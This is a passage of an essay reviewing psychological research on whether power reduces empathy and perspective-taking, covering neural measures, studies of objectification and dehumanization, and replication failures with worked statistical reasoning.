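In *Social Class Affects Mu-Suppression during Action Observation*, Varnum, Blais and Brewer (2015) showed 56 people a video of a hand opening and closing. They combined family income, parents' education and participants' own view of their social rank into one measure of class. Participants of higher class tended to show weaker mu suppression (a correlation of 0.29). The confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.51, so the true relationship could be anything from negligible to strong. The correlation was somewhat stronger when the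 researchers left out one unusual participant.

The relationship at the left electrode was the weakest of the three (0.17) and not statistically significant. One would expect the clearest result there, because the video showed a right hand and the left side of the brain controls the right hand. Varnum and his co-authors say they don't know why the relationship was weakest there.

In *Social class affects neural empathic responses*, Varnum, Blais and colleagues (2015) measured a brain wave in 58 people as they looked at neutral faces and faces in pain. The wave appears less than a fifth of a second after someone sees a face and is usually larger when the face shows pain. This difference was smaller in people from higher classes, but the relationship was significant at only two of nine electrodes, with correlations of about -0.27 and -0.28.

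The same people from higher classes tended to rate themselves as more empathic. Varnum and his colleagues suggest that they may not realize how little they respond to others' pain, or may want to look good. Another possible explanation is that the brain wave is a poor measure of empathy. Self-rated empathy was not significantly related to it at any electrode.

Neither study assigned class at random. Researchers have also made people feel powerful or powerless by asking them to recall having or lacking power, then shown them pictures of others in pain. In one experiment, both groups had a stronger early brain response to painful pictures than to neutral ones, but only the high-power group also had a stronger later response. In another, power increased the early visual response to all the pictures, painful or not. If smaller brain waves in wealthy people count as evidence of less empathy, these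 results should count against the idea that power reduces empathy.

### Mirroring and mentalizing are different

Suppose a supervisor watches her clerk reach for the phone. Her motor system may respond to the movement of his arm, a response called mirroring. She may also work out that he is about to call his sick child's school and is worried about what he'll hear. Neuroscientists call this mentalizing, which means thinking about another person's thoughts and feelings. Mentalizing is much closer to perspective-taking than mirroring is, and it relies largely on other parts of the brain, although the two processes can work together. A weak mirroring response would not show that the supervisor had misunderstood the clerk's worry.

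Muscatell, Morelli and colleagues (2012) used brain scans to study mentalizing directly in *Social status modulates neural activity in the mentalizing network*. Sixteen students looked at photographs and read short passages. Some passages described an object, such as a flash drive, while others gave a student's thoughts about a new term or going to lunch with a friend. Participants also marked their own standing at the university on a ten-rung ladder.

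Students who placed themselves lower on the ladder had more activity in several mentalizing regions when they read about people than when they read about objects. Time spent on the passages did not seem to explain the difference. But two other regions that the researchers had included in the mentalizing network showed no such relationship, and each student read only two passages about people and two about objects.

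A second study scanned 22 adolescents aged 12 and 13 while they looked at angry faces. Those from families with lower incomes and less education had more activity in one of the same mentalizing regions and in the amygdala, which responds to emotional and important events. This fits the idea that people with fewer resources have to watch out for trouble. An angry adult may be a bigger problem for a child whose family is less able to deal with the consequences.

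These results are closer to the behavioural question than the TMS results, because participants were reading about someone's thoughts or looking at a face. However, Muscatell and colleagues measured brain activity rather than how accurately participants understood other people. More activity could mean that someone understands others better, or that she is working harder to reach the same understanding. Muscatell and colleagues also studied status and class, so their findings do not show what happens when someone gains control over other people.

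### Does a weaker response mean less empathy?

A smaller twitch is evidence of less empathy only if the two are reliably linked, and studies of pain show that this link can be unreliable. According to the 2019 review *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, when people watch a needle go into a hand muscle, the twitch in their own matching muscle is smaller than when they watch a harmless touch. The size of the reduction was related to how much pain they thought the other person felt and how empathic they considered themselves. In this task, researchers would therefore take a smaller twitch as a sign of more empathy.

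Even that interpretation is open to dispute. De Coster and colleagues argued in 2014 that the twitch shrinks because the observer cannot prevent the pain. If so, someone able to pull the hand away might respond differently while caring just as much about its owner. This complicates research on power, because powerful people have control over what happens. Bucchioni, Fossataro and colleagues (2016), in *Empathy or ownership*, tested another possibility, that observers respond because they experience the hand as their own. They showed the hand from the angle at which people see either their own hands or someone else's. The pain response appeared only when the hand was shown from the observer's own angle, which counts against the theory that the response reflects feeling for others.

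Researchers also disagree about how automatic motor resonance is. In *Low or High-Level Motor Coding?*, Amoruso and Finisguerra (2019) describe the traditional view that it is an inner copy of the observed movement, and newer findings that context, motivation and social factors can change it. If the newer findings are right, an effect of power is less surprising but has more possible explanations. For example, a person might respond weakly because rubber balls don't interest her.

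Defenders can reasonably point to the review *Vicarious motor activation during action perception*, which describes extensive evidence that the brain areas people use to act largely overlap with those that respond when they see others act. This overlap makes it plausible that motor activity helps people understand actions. Some evidence also links motor resonance to empathy. *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans*, a TMS study of 35 people that recorded from four muscles, found more resonance in people with higher emotional empathy scores when they watched a hand reach to grasp another person. But it found no resonance when people watched a hand grasp an object, which seems more like squeezing a ball.

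Another reply is that studies using different methods agree. The editorial *How Do Motivational States Influence Motor Resonance?* treats the results on power, class and Instagram status as converging, and unrelated errors would be unlikely to keep pushing them in the same direction. PsyPost's *Lower-income individuals show greater physiological attunement in social interactions* describes related evidence from live conversations, in which people of lower socioeconomic status were more physiologically in tune with their partners, whatever the partner's status. But publication bias can make small studies seem to agree, and most of this work measures class or status rather than power. The main evidence that *power* weakens motor resonance is still one experiment with a recall prime.

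Farwaha and Obhi offer a more modest defence. They admit that they can't say what role mirroring plays in empathy, but argue that mirroring is still a useful marker of sensitivity to other people's behaviour. This is fair if "sensitivity" means only that the motor system responds to what others do. A powerful person could then be less sensitive in this sense and still know, or care, that her clerk is frightened.

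## The view that power makes people value others for their usefulness

Some psychologists expect that when people gain power over others, they care more about what those people can do for them and less about whether those people are kind or good company. A supervisor with this attitude could still read her clerks' faces perfectly, but she would think of the clerks mainly as a way to get lorries loaded.

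### Managers who could change their workers' pay

In one of the earliest experiments, "Does Power Corrupt?" (1972), David Kipnis put 28 business students in charge of workers on a simulated job. Half of these managers could give raises, cut pay or transfer people, while the other half could only try to persuade. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), the managers with the extra powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers, and only 32 of those attempts (16 percent) relied on persuasion. The other managers had no alternative to persuasion, so the more interesting result is that the managers with a choice used it so rarely.

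Afterwards, the managers with extra powers rated their workers lower on ability and value to the company, and were less inclined to rehire or promote them. The more often managers had tried to influence their workers, the lower they tended to rate them. The two groups of managers did not differ in self-esteem.

Kipnis also asked whether the managers would like to meet their workers for a coffee or a Coke. Of those with extra powers, 35 percent said yes, compared with 79 percent of the others. Each group had 14 managers, so 5 people said yes in the first group and 11 in the second. The odds ratio is 6.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2 to 35, so the experiment gives little information about the size of the effect.

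The way managers explained their workers' effort may explain the low ratings. Managers who relied on persuasion were almost three times as likely to think that the workers were motivated from within. Managers with extra powers more often credited something external, such as pay. Suppose a supervisor offers a clerk twenty pounds to stay late and finish an order. When he stays, she can't tell whether he would have done it anyway, so she gives him less credit than she would give a clerk who stayed because she asked. Her inference is partly reasonable, but her low opinion of his motivation is also partly a result of her choice to offer the money.

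Kipnis's results do not fit neatly with the idea that power makes people value others for their usefulness. His powerful managers thought their workers were *less* useful. They also wanted less social contact with them, which is a loss of regard, but not the kind this view describes.

The experiment was small, and as of 2013 MacLellan had found no published replication, even after asking several experts. His own version had only seven participants. All four managers with extra powers offered their workers raises, but he counted only threats of punishment as uses of power. His suggestion that managers had become reluctant to use their power therefore has little support.

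### Useful people and active goals

*Power and the Objectification of Social Targets* (2008), by Deborah Gruenfeld, Ena Inesi, Joe Magee and Adam Galinsky, is the best-known research on this subject and reports six studies. The researchers began by asking some participants to describe a real person at work who reported to them or had much less power than they did, and others to describe a colleague with about as much power as they had. Both groups then rated ten statements, such as "I tend to contact this person when I need something from him/her". According to Schaerer and colleagues, participants who described someone they had power over saw that person more in terms of their own goals than participants who described an equal did.

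According to the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Gruenfeld and her colleagues also found that executives were more inclined than MBA students to see relationships as a means to personal success. This comparison is much weaker evidence about the effects of power. Executives are usually older than students, and some may have become executives because they were good at using their contacts.

The other five studies were experiments. Gruenfeld and her colleagues made participants feel more or less powerful, gave them work, sexual or social goals, and measured how much they wanted to approach or spend time with another person. Participants who felt powerful preferred people who could advance their goals, even if those people weren't very nice. Usefulness mattered less to participants in the low-power and neutral groups.

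Defining usefulness by the participant's goal was a good choice. Suppose a supervisor needs someone to drive a forklift on Saturday. A rude clerk with a licence is more useful to her than a charming clerk without one. If she is planning the staff party, the charming clerk is more useful. She would prefer the same clerk both times if she simply liked skilled people, but her preference would change with her goal if she valued people for their usefulness.

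Power made people respond more to others' usefulness when they had an active goal, and did not simply make them colder toward everyone. So the supervisor may see the rude clerk as a forklift driver on Friday afternoon but not on Monday. The pattern could still be common in workplaces, because people in charge nearly always have something to get done.

Gruenfeld and her colleagues explain the result with approach-inhibition theory, which holds that power makes people readier to pursue rewards. Someone who can help you reach a goal is worth approaching, much as a useful object is. Fiske thinks bosses tend to overlook their subordinates, but both accounts could be right about the same boss. She may hardly notice a clerk for weeks, then go looking for him when she needs a forklift driver.

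The main strength of these experiments is that the pattern appeared across several ways of creating power, several kinds of goal and several measures of approach. As with other experiments on feeling powerful, the results may not apply to someone who has run a department for ten years.

Gruenfeld does not think objectification is always bad. She told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it is "what makes organizations work", since anyone who wants to have an impact, even to save the world, has to enlist other people. But she also thinks it does damage, because subordinates may have to go along with goals that are against their interests and may start to think of themselves in terms of what they can do for others. She suggests they talk openly with the boss about their own goals, but admits this is harder for people with little power.

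### People with little power do it too

If power makes people objectify others by making them readier to pursue rewards, people who lack power should objectify others *less* than people in equal relationships do. Schaerer and colleagues found 13 studies of power and objectification, but none had made this comparison, so they made it themselves with two online samples of 900 people.

Each participant described a working relationship with someone they had power over, someone with equal power or someone who had power over them. About half of each sample then completed the ten-item scale from Gruenfeld's research, answering each item from 1 to 7. Schaerer and colleagues registered their predictions and analysis for the second sample before collecting its data. They also collected a smaller third sample of 259 people. The table gives the average objectification scores.

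| Sample | Participant has more power | Equal power | Participant has less power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.54 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Second (preregistered) | 4.43 | 3.81 | 4.55 |
| Third (smaller) | 4.49 | 3.86 | 4.47 |

People with more power scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than equals in each sample. But people with less power also scored higher than equals, by 0.58, 0.85 and 0.76 standard deviations. Across the three samples, the difference between the more and less powerful groups averages almost zero, and the combined data rule out a difference of more than about 0.15 standard deviations in either direction.

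The writing task had similar effects on objectification in the high-power and low-power groups, but opposite effects on speaking up. The other half of the main samples said how likely they would be to speak first in situations such as a brainstorming meeting. People with more power said they would be the most likely to speak first, followed by equals and then people with less power.

People objectify others more in unequal relationships, whichever side they are on. A study with only two groups can easily miss this pattern, even if its measurements are correct. A researcher with only the first and last columns of the table would have compared 4.54 with 4.43 and concluded that power has nothing to do with objectification. A researcher with only the first two columns would have concluded that power makes people objectify others, and might have assumed that taking power away would make them stop.

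Researchers have often drawn conclusions that their comparison groups could not support. Schaerer and colleagues found that in studies comparing high power with low power, with no neutral group, researchers attributed the result to high power in 52.5 percent of cases and to low power in 6.2 percent. Of the 74 studies that compared a single power group with a neutral one, 71 used a high-power group.

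Schaerer and colleagues explain their result by arguing that people enter unequal relationships mostly to get something. An employer sees an employee as a provider of labour, and the employee sees the employer as a source of income. Powerful people sometimes notice this, and can feel used too. In *Objects of desire*, by Inesi, Lee and Rios, power-holders interpreted apparently kind acts by subordinates as attempts to win favour, and came to define themselves more by the qualities that went with their power.

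However, the scale may partly measure what relationships are like rather than how people regard each other. A clerk who contacts his supervisor only when he wants a day off will agree that he contacts her when he needs something, but he may like her and not want to bother her. Colleagues of equal rank are more likely to chat without needing anything, so they will score lower even if they respect each other no more. This objection applies equally to the scale's original use by Gruenfeld and her colleagues.

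It doesn't apply to their five experiments, in which participants responded to people who were more or less useful to them. Usefulness mattered more to the powerful participants than to the powerless ones. Both sets of results can be true if the studies measured different things. A clerk may think of his supervisor mainly as a source of wages but have little opportunity to seek out more useful people, because he doesn't choose whom he works for. The supervisor has that opportunity when choosing whom to put on the Saturday shift.

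### The effect of being at work

Objectification may also have more to do with work than with power. Belmi and Schroeder ran seven studies with 2,712 people on how ordinary people treat one another at work, whatever their position. In one study, participants objectified the same individuals more when shown pictures of them at work, for instance in an office, than somewhere like a coffee shop. In another, participants objectified others more when the researchers described the same event as more work-related.

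Belmi and Schroeder also asked working adults about their interactions throughout the day and collected about 2,300 reports. People objectified others more in work interactions than in the rest of their lives. This supports the experiments because it comes from real interactions.

They argue that work encourages people to calculate the costs and benefits of what they do, including the benefits of spending time with someone. To test this, they nudged some participants to think less calculatingly, and those participants objectified others less in work settings. They also cite earlier research in which students were more likely to betray a partner in a game when the experimenters called it the "Wall Street game" rather than the "Community game".

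This is another reason to doubt the comparison between executives and MBA students, since executives have probably spent more of their lives in settings that reward calculation. It is less of a problem for the comparison between unequal and equal colleagues, because all of those relationships were professional. Inequality therefore seems to be associated with some objectification beyond what work produces by itself.

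People appear to notice and dislike being treated as tools. Employees who perceived more objectification in their workplace felt less belonging and experienced more incivility. Job applicants who read company mission statements full of calculating language expected more objectification and were less interested in applying. The employee result is only a correlation, and unhappy employees may be quicker to feel like tools.

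### Seeing less powerful people as less human

Other researchers have studied dehumanization, which doesn't require wanting to use the other person. Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013), in *Less power = less human?*, put undergraduates in pairs and gave one member of each pair more power. In the first experiment the pairs cooperated on a mock hiring task, and in the second they competed in a game. Afterwards they rated each other on personality traits, including some that people think distinguish humans from other animals. The more powerful partners attributed fewer of these uniquely human traits to the less powerful ones.

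ProSocial World's *More power leads to more dehumanization* describes experiments with about 300 students in randomly assigned roles, so the result can't be explained by callous people seeking power. It also appeared in both cooperation and competition, which suggests that powerful people can dehumanize someone without seeing them as a rival.

But the experiments had the same problem that Schaerer and colleagues describe. Gwinn told the University of Colorado Boulder (2013), "We don't know whose perception is being affected." Power may have made people see their partners as less human, or lacking power may have made people see their partners as *more* human. The roles may also have changed how people behaved. Someone who makes the decisions in a hiring task has more chances to seem thoughtful than someone who carries them out, and this might affect how their partners rate them.

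*Power increases dehumanization* (2011), by Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel, requires more caution because Stapel fabricated data on a large scale. Levelt (2013), who chaired one of the three committees that investigated him, reports that 55 of his 137 publications were fraudulent and that there was serious evidence of fraud in another 10.

*Flawed science*, the committees' final report (Levelt, Drenth and Noort, 2012), lists *Power increases dehumanization* among the publications they examined, but not among those in which they found fraud. They did find fraud in a different 2011 paper by Lammers and Stapel, about racist bias in legal decisions. Lammers told Callaway, in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist*, that he had collected all the data for his PhD himself, and his dissertation was not under suspicion. But he finished the dissertation in 2008, so this may not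 cover *Power increases dehumanization*, which dates from 2011. The fact that the committees didn't find fraud in the paper also doesn't show that the research was good. Its results deserve some weight, but no conclusion about power should depend on them.

*Power leads us to dehumanise others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes three studies. In the first, 102 students read about the people of a poor, fictional country called Aurelia. Students who generally felt more powerful rated the Aurelians as less civilised and more childish. In the second, some students wrote about having power and others about a trip to the supermarket. Those who had written about power were more willing to support moving Aurelian slum-dwellers to an undeveloped region against their will, and they dehumanised the Aurelians more.

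In the third study, 50 students played a senior surgeon, a junior surgeon or a nurse, and chose between two treatments for a patient with an abdominal growth. Students in more senior roles chose the more effective but more painful treatment more often. Students playing the senior surgeon also rated the patient as more passive and less sensitive.

Lammers and Stapel argued that dehumanization helps powerful people make painful decisions, because the suffering they cause would otherwise overwhelm them. In both experiments, the decision statistically accounted for much of the link between power and dehumanization. This does not establish the order of events, since someone who already thinks a patient feels little will find it easier to choose a painful treatment. Even if their argument is right, it has little to do with usefulness, because the senior surgeon is trying to cure the patient and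 has no apparent use for him.

Other evidence goes against a general link between power and dehumanization. In a doctoral thesis, Johnson (2023) used a more direct measure, the Ascent of Human scale, on which people openly rate how human they consider various groups. Two studies found that social power had no effect on these ratings. In one, participants reported how powerful they felt and then rated different social groups. The results suggest that feeling powerful does not make people generally readier to call others less than human. They don't directly contradict Gwinn and colleagues, whose participants used a subtler measure to rate a partner they had just dealt with.

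### Whether usefulness crowds out other kinds of regard

In *On the Nature of Objectification*, Edward Orehek and Casey Weaverling argue that treating people as means is inevitable and not always wrong. On this view, people can find someone useful and also value them in other ways, and finding them useful may even encourage this. Belmi and Schroeder cite them among the researchers who find that people appreciate those who help them reach their goals, and also cite evidence that relationships tend to be closer and stronger when people are more useful to each other.

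This seems right about many working relationships. A supervisor may first notice a clerk because he can fix the scheduling software, then grow fond of him over the hours they spend working on it. He may also enjoy being the person she turns to.

So evidence that power makes people care more about usefulness is not yet evidence that they care less about anything else. A simple calculation shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose the supervisor's wish to work with someone is

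*a* × usefulness + *b* × kindness,

where *a* and *b* are the weights she gives to each quality. One clerk scores 6 for usefulness and 2 for kindness, and another scores 3 for usefulness and 6 for kindness. If both weights are 1, the totals are 8 and 9, so she prefers the kind clerk.

Now suppose power doubles the weight on usefulness. The totals become 14 for the useful clerk and 12 for the other, so she prefers the useful one, though kindness counts as much as before. If power instead halves the weight on kindness and leaves usefulness alone, the totals are 7 and 6, and she again prefers the useful clerk. She makes the same choice in both cases, but she cares less about kindness only in the second.

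The experiments by Gruenfeld and her colleagues come closest to showing that powerful people value usefulness at the expense of other qualities, because they varied both how useful people were and what else they had to offer. Powerful participants were drawn to useful people even when those people weren't nice. Power may have made them care less about niceness, or it may only have made them care more about usefulness. Gruenfeld told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that powerful people are "less prone to value a relationship for the sake of the relationship", but a preference for useful people isn't enough to support that claim.

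The ten-item scale does not settle the matter either. One item does contrast the two kinds of regard, because people say whether they think more about what the other person can do for them than about what they can do in return. But in another item they say whether the relationship is important because it helps them accomplish their goals, and someone could agree with that about a colleague who was also a close friend.

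Studies by Kipnis and by Gwinn and colleagues provide evidence that other kinds of regard decline with power, or at least differ with it. Kipnis's managers were less interested in having a coffee with their workers, and Gwinn's more powerful students credited their partners with fewer human traits. But neither result shows that usefulness was the cause. Kipnis's managers had a lower opinion of what their workers could do, and Gwinn's experiments were about human traits, not usefulness.

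MacLellan suggests reconciling Kipnis with Gruenfeld by supposing that powerful people may approach their subordinates for strategic reasons without wanting personal contact. The supervisor would seek out her forklift driver when she needed him for work, but eat lunch without him. To show that her interest in his usefulness had replaced her interest in him as a person, researchers would need to know whether she enjoyed having lunch with him before she was in charge.

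## The view that the findings are weak or unreliable

Some psychologists doubt much of the research on power because several effects shrank or vanished when researchers repeated the experiments with more people, and because the most common methods give nobody any real power. But if writing an essay about power doesn't make people powerful, then a failed replication that used the same essay task is also poor evidence about what power does.

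### The e-mail experiment with 2,969 people

The largest test of power and perspective-taking is in *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which tested ten published effects on students at 20 sites in the United States and Canada, and most of the effects on an online sample too. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether results depend on the time of the semester, because many psychologists suspect that students who sign up late make worse participants. They had little reason to want any effect to fail, since an effect that never appears can't vary over the semester.

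One of the ten was the sarcastic e-mail task. Ebersole and colleagues asked the original researchers for their materials and for advice on what the effect might depend on, then revised the procedure after feedback. Participants recalled an experience of having high or low power, then judged how the praise for the restaurant would come across. Lower scores meant more sarcastic and less sincere.

| | High-power average | Low-power average | d | 95% interval |
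|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (42 people) | 3.74 | 4.84 | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.41 |
| Many Labs 3 (2,969 people) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 0.03 | -0.04 to 0.10 |

In the replication, the average high-power participant gave a more self-centred answer than 51 percent of the low-power group, compared with 78 percent in the original. The top of the confidence interval is 54 percent. One site found a significant effect in the predicted direction, which is roughly what we would expect by chance with about 20 sites.

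The two high-power groups gave almost identical answers, but the two low-power groups differed by more than a point. That gap is over three times the standard error (the typical error due to chance) of the original low-power average, so chance alone doesn't explain it very well. Perhaps the low-power essay affected the original students differently from the later ones. But that would be an effect of *lacking* power, whereas the famous claim is that having power makes people worse at seeing other viewpoints.

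Other results from the same participants weigh against the objection that they were tired or careless, which a defender might raise because each of them did up to ten tasks in about half an hour. They showed a large Stroop effect (d = 0.88), meaning they were slower to name the colour of a word's letters when the word spelled a different colour. A prime about movement also changed how they understood an ambiguous sentence about time, though less than in the original study. People who wrote longer essays about power were no more likely to show the power effect.

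Seven of the ten effects were close to zero in the form that Ebersole and colleagues first tested, so the problem is not limited to research on power. They repeated only one of the four experiments on perspective-taking, did not ask participants to read emotions from faces, and had no neutral group. Their result is strong evidence that this essay has little or no effect on this task, but much weaker evidence about managers.

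### The letter E and its odds ratio

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the task in which people draw a letter E on their foreheads. They ran it in person and then adapted it for American and British participants online. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

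We can compare this with the original by working out the odds ratio from the raw counts. These were as follows.

| | Self-oriented E | E for others to read |
|---|---|---|
| High power | 8 | 16 |
| Low power | 4 | 29 |

The odds of drawing a self-oriented E were 8/16 = 0.5 in the high-power group and 4/29 ≈ 0.138 in the low-power group, for an odds ratio of about 3.6.

Odds ratios are lopsided, because everything below "no difference" has to fit between 0 and 1 while everything above it can go on forever. Statisticians therefore calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio, which here is 1.29. Its standard error is

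√(1/8 + 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/29) ≈ 0.69.

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from about -0.06 to 2.64. Turning these back into ratios gives roughly 0.9 to 14.

More than half of the total under the square root comes from the 1/4, which represents the four low-power students who drew the self-oriented E. If two more low-power students had drawn it, the odds ratio would have been 2.25. Because two students could change the result this much, it is risky to draw conclusions about power from it.

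The replications rule out an odds ratio as large as 3.6. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk don't state which group's odds they divided by the other's, but inverting their ratio gives an interval from 0.75 to 1.8, which also excludes 3.6. The replications don't rule out a small effect, and neither did the original experiment, whose interval starts at 0.9. The two sets of results are therefore statistically compatible if power has a small effect on this task or none.

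### Why small experiments report large effects

Publication bias exaggerates effects most when samples are small.

Suppose an experimenter splits 42 people into two groups of 21. The standard error of d is then about √(1/21 + 1/21) ≈ 0.309. A result is significant by the usual standard only if d is at least 2.02 standard errors from zero, which is 2.02 × 0.309 ≈ 0.62. An observed d of 0.5 would therefore not be significant, even if the true effect were exactly 0.5.

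If the true effect is 0.3, an experiment with 42 people would find a significant effect in the right direction only about 16 percent of the time. Those significant estimates would average about 0.8, more than twice the true effect. If power had no effect, 2.5 percent of such experiments would still reach significance in the predicted direction, with an average estimate of about 0.75.

The original estimate from the e-mail task was 0.77. A significant result from 42 people would be about that large whether the true effect was modest or zero, so we can infer very little about the size of the effect from the estimate. Estimates like this can enter the literature without any cheating if experimenters don't publish their failed studies.

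Agreement between several experiments is harder to explain this way, unless a fair number of studies and analyses went unreported. The replications make such unreported work more likely for the e-mail and letter tasks. An experimenter would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, the largest within Ebersole and colleagues' interval.

### Golf, stereotypes and risk

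Other effects of power have also replicated poorly. In 2012 Burgmer and Englich reported that people who had written about having power putted golf balls and threw darts much better (d = 0.71 and 0.73). Golf has little to do with understanding people, but the experiment used the same kind of recall prime as much of the work on perspective-taking.

Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, ran the golf experiment twice and also tried other tasks, such as tracing a drawing in a mirror. In their first attempt, the power group sank 4.25 putts out of eight and the control group sank 4.05. In case the task had been too easy, they doubled the distance, but again found no significant difference. Across 603 people, the effect of power on motor skill was 0.09, with an interval from -0.07 to 0.22. Adding the original data raises the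 effect to 0.19 and the bottom of the interval to just above zero, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported in 2009 that power over others and freedom from others' influence have opposite effects on stereotyping, but that both make people more willing to pursue rewards. Stapel fabricated data in other work, which gave researchers an extra reason to want an independent test. In *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated the experiment with 295 people, up from 113 in the original.

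Mayiwar and Lai did not reproduce the effect on readiness to pursue rewards, which is a central prediction of the approach-inhibition theory. They found that people who recalled power over others stereotyped less than people who recalled being free from others' influence, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The effects were also much smaller than in the original study.

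*Social and Personal Power*, a reply from the original team, argues that these results largely support the 2009 findings. It attributes the weaker effect on stereotyping to an unreliable measure, and the missing effect on approach to a change in the instructions. The explanation for stereotyping is reasonable, because an unreliable measure makes real effects look smaller. But the reply also counts it as a success that the two kinds of power led to similar levels of approach, which would also happen if neither had any effect.

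Khademi and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they tested whether power makes people take risks. Power had a small effect on how willing people *said* they were to take risks, but no significant effect on either of two measures in which participants' choices affected their pay. This is worrying for a field that relies so heavily on questionnaires and imaginary situations.

Recent research on power has produced small effects too. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (2024) reports experiments on whether power makes people overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Only one experiment found a significant effect on its own. The pooled correlation was 0.07, or a d of about 0.14.

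None of this directly tests whether power makes people value others for their usefulness. Ebersole and colleagues did not include any of the objectification experiments. Schaerer and colleagues used large samples and reproduced one result from that research, that people score higher on the objectification scale when describing a subordinate than when describing an equal. That is encouraging for the scale, but it doesn't test the experimental finding that powerful people preferred useful company.

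### Whether remembering power makes people powerful

A recall prime could fail because it doesn't make people feel powerful. Cusack and colleagues checked this in two ways in their first golf experiment. Raters who didn't know which group each essay came from scored the essays for power from 1 to 8. The power group's essays averaged 5.43 and the control group's averaged 1.25, so participants had clearly followed the instructions. But when participants rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, from 1 to 5, the power group averaged 3.53 and the control group 3.27.

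The control group had written about an ordinary interaction from the day before. People often feel in charge when they chat with a friend, and a student who writes about running a summer camp may mostly remember feeling overwhelmed. In the second golf experiment, the power group reported feeling more in charge than the control group, by 3.94 to 3.23, so the prime doesn't always fail to produce that difference. But even when Cusack and colleagues looked only at the people in the first experiment whose feelings matched their group, they found no significant difference in golf performance.

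Khademi and colleagues add that researchers can't control which memories people choose. One participant may remember deciding who got a bonus, and another may remember being the only person who could fix the computer. These are different kinds of power and may have different effects.

Sturm and Antonakis object that asking participants to recall having power doesn't give them any, and that participants' decisions often have no consequences. They think some published effects may therefore be impossible to reproduce, or may come from demand effects.

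Besides hinting at the hypothesis, the essay may give some participants a role to act out. A participant who has written about having power has described herself as a powerful person, so it feels natural to keep acting as powerful people are supposed to act. Participants who write about what they did yesterday aren't given such a role. The two groups could then behave differently even if power doesn't change how people treat each other.

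Sturm and Antonakis also criticize the common practice of checking that a prime has worked by counting references to power in the essays, because the count shows only that people wrote what the experimenter told them to write. Khademi and colleagues found that asking participants directly, before the main task, how powerful they felt made them substantially more likely to guess the hypothesis.

These are good objections to experiments that ask about attitudes, such as whether it would be acceptable to move slum-dwellers against their will, but they explain the original e-mail result less convincingly. If the original participants had been acting the part of a self-centred boss, Ebersole and colleagues' participants would probably have done so too, since they wrote the same sort of essay. Chance and selective publication explain the original result better.

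Sturm and Antonakis recommend giving participants real control over other people's money, for example in a dictator game. Experimenters can vary the amount of power by changing how many people the dictator's decision affects, without using the word "power". They also favor subtler primes, such as seating someone in a high-status person's chair. The case for such primes now looks weaker, because Khademi and colleagues cite several failed attempts to replicate well-known priming results.

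### Memories that come easily and memories that don't

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the recall prime in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, arguing that it sometimes fails because it works only when the memory comes easily. Someone who has to search for a time when she had power may conclude that she doesn't usually have much. They build on older research in which people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to list six.

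In the first experiment, 97 Americans recalled having or lacking power, rated how confident they felt and then said how easily the memory had come to mind. Among people who found it relatively easy to remember, those who recalled having power were 1.17 points more confident on a seven-point scale than those who recalled lacking it. There was almost no difference among people who found it relatively hard.

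Lammers and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people how quickly they would move out at a landlord's request, and whether it was acceptable to speed when late for an appointment. In these two experiments, the effect of power tended to reverse for people who had trouble remembering, but not significantly. In a fourth experiment, they varied how hard it was to remember by asking some people for two memories and others for eight.

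This idea is plausible, and the fourth experiment supports it without relying on differences between people who remember easily and people who don't. But in the experiments on the landlord and on speeding, power had no significant effect on average, which is awkward for the prime's defenders. A researcher who ran either experiment without asking about ease would have reported a failure.

Ease of recall also seems unlikely to explain the e-mail replication. Lammers and colleagues did not test perspective-taking. Their participants mostly found the task easy, with average ratings between about 5 and 6 out of 7 in the first three experiments. If Ebersole and colleagues' participants were similar, most of them should have shown the effect. For the overall effect to be d = 0.03 across nearly 3,000 people, the results from those who found recall hard would have had to cancel out the results from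 those who found it easy almost exactly.

### What a p-curve can and cannot show

The broadest defence of the research comes from Galinsky, Turek and colleagues (2024), in *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* To test whether differences between men and women resemble differences between people with more and less power, they collected significant effects from published experiments with high-power and low-power groups and sorted them into 59 findings. They also ran a p-curve on 270 of the effects, which tests whether a set of significant results could all be flukes.

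A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones should fall below 0.01, a fifth between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. A real effect makes very small p-values more common. In experiments with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, nearly three-quarters of the significant p-values should be below 0.01 and only about 3 percent between 0.04 and 0.05.

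Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced p-curve analysis in 2014. It uses only significant results, so unpublished failures don't distort it in the usual way. If small p-values are much more common than large ones, selective reporting can't be the only reason for the results. Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) say that such a set of results has "evidential value".

The power experiments passed this test easily. Small p-values were far more common than large ones, and Galinsky and colleagues estimated that the experiments had an average 84 percent chance of detecting the effects they studied. They also found evidential value in a separate analysis of effects on communion, a broad category that includes cooperation, perspective-taking, sociability and dehumanization. These results are strong evidence against the view that the whole literature is noise.

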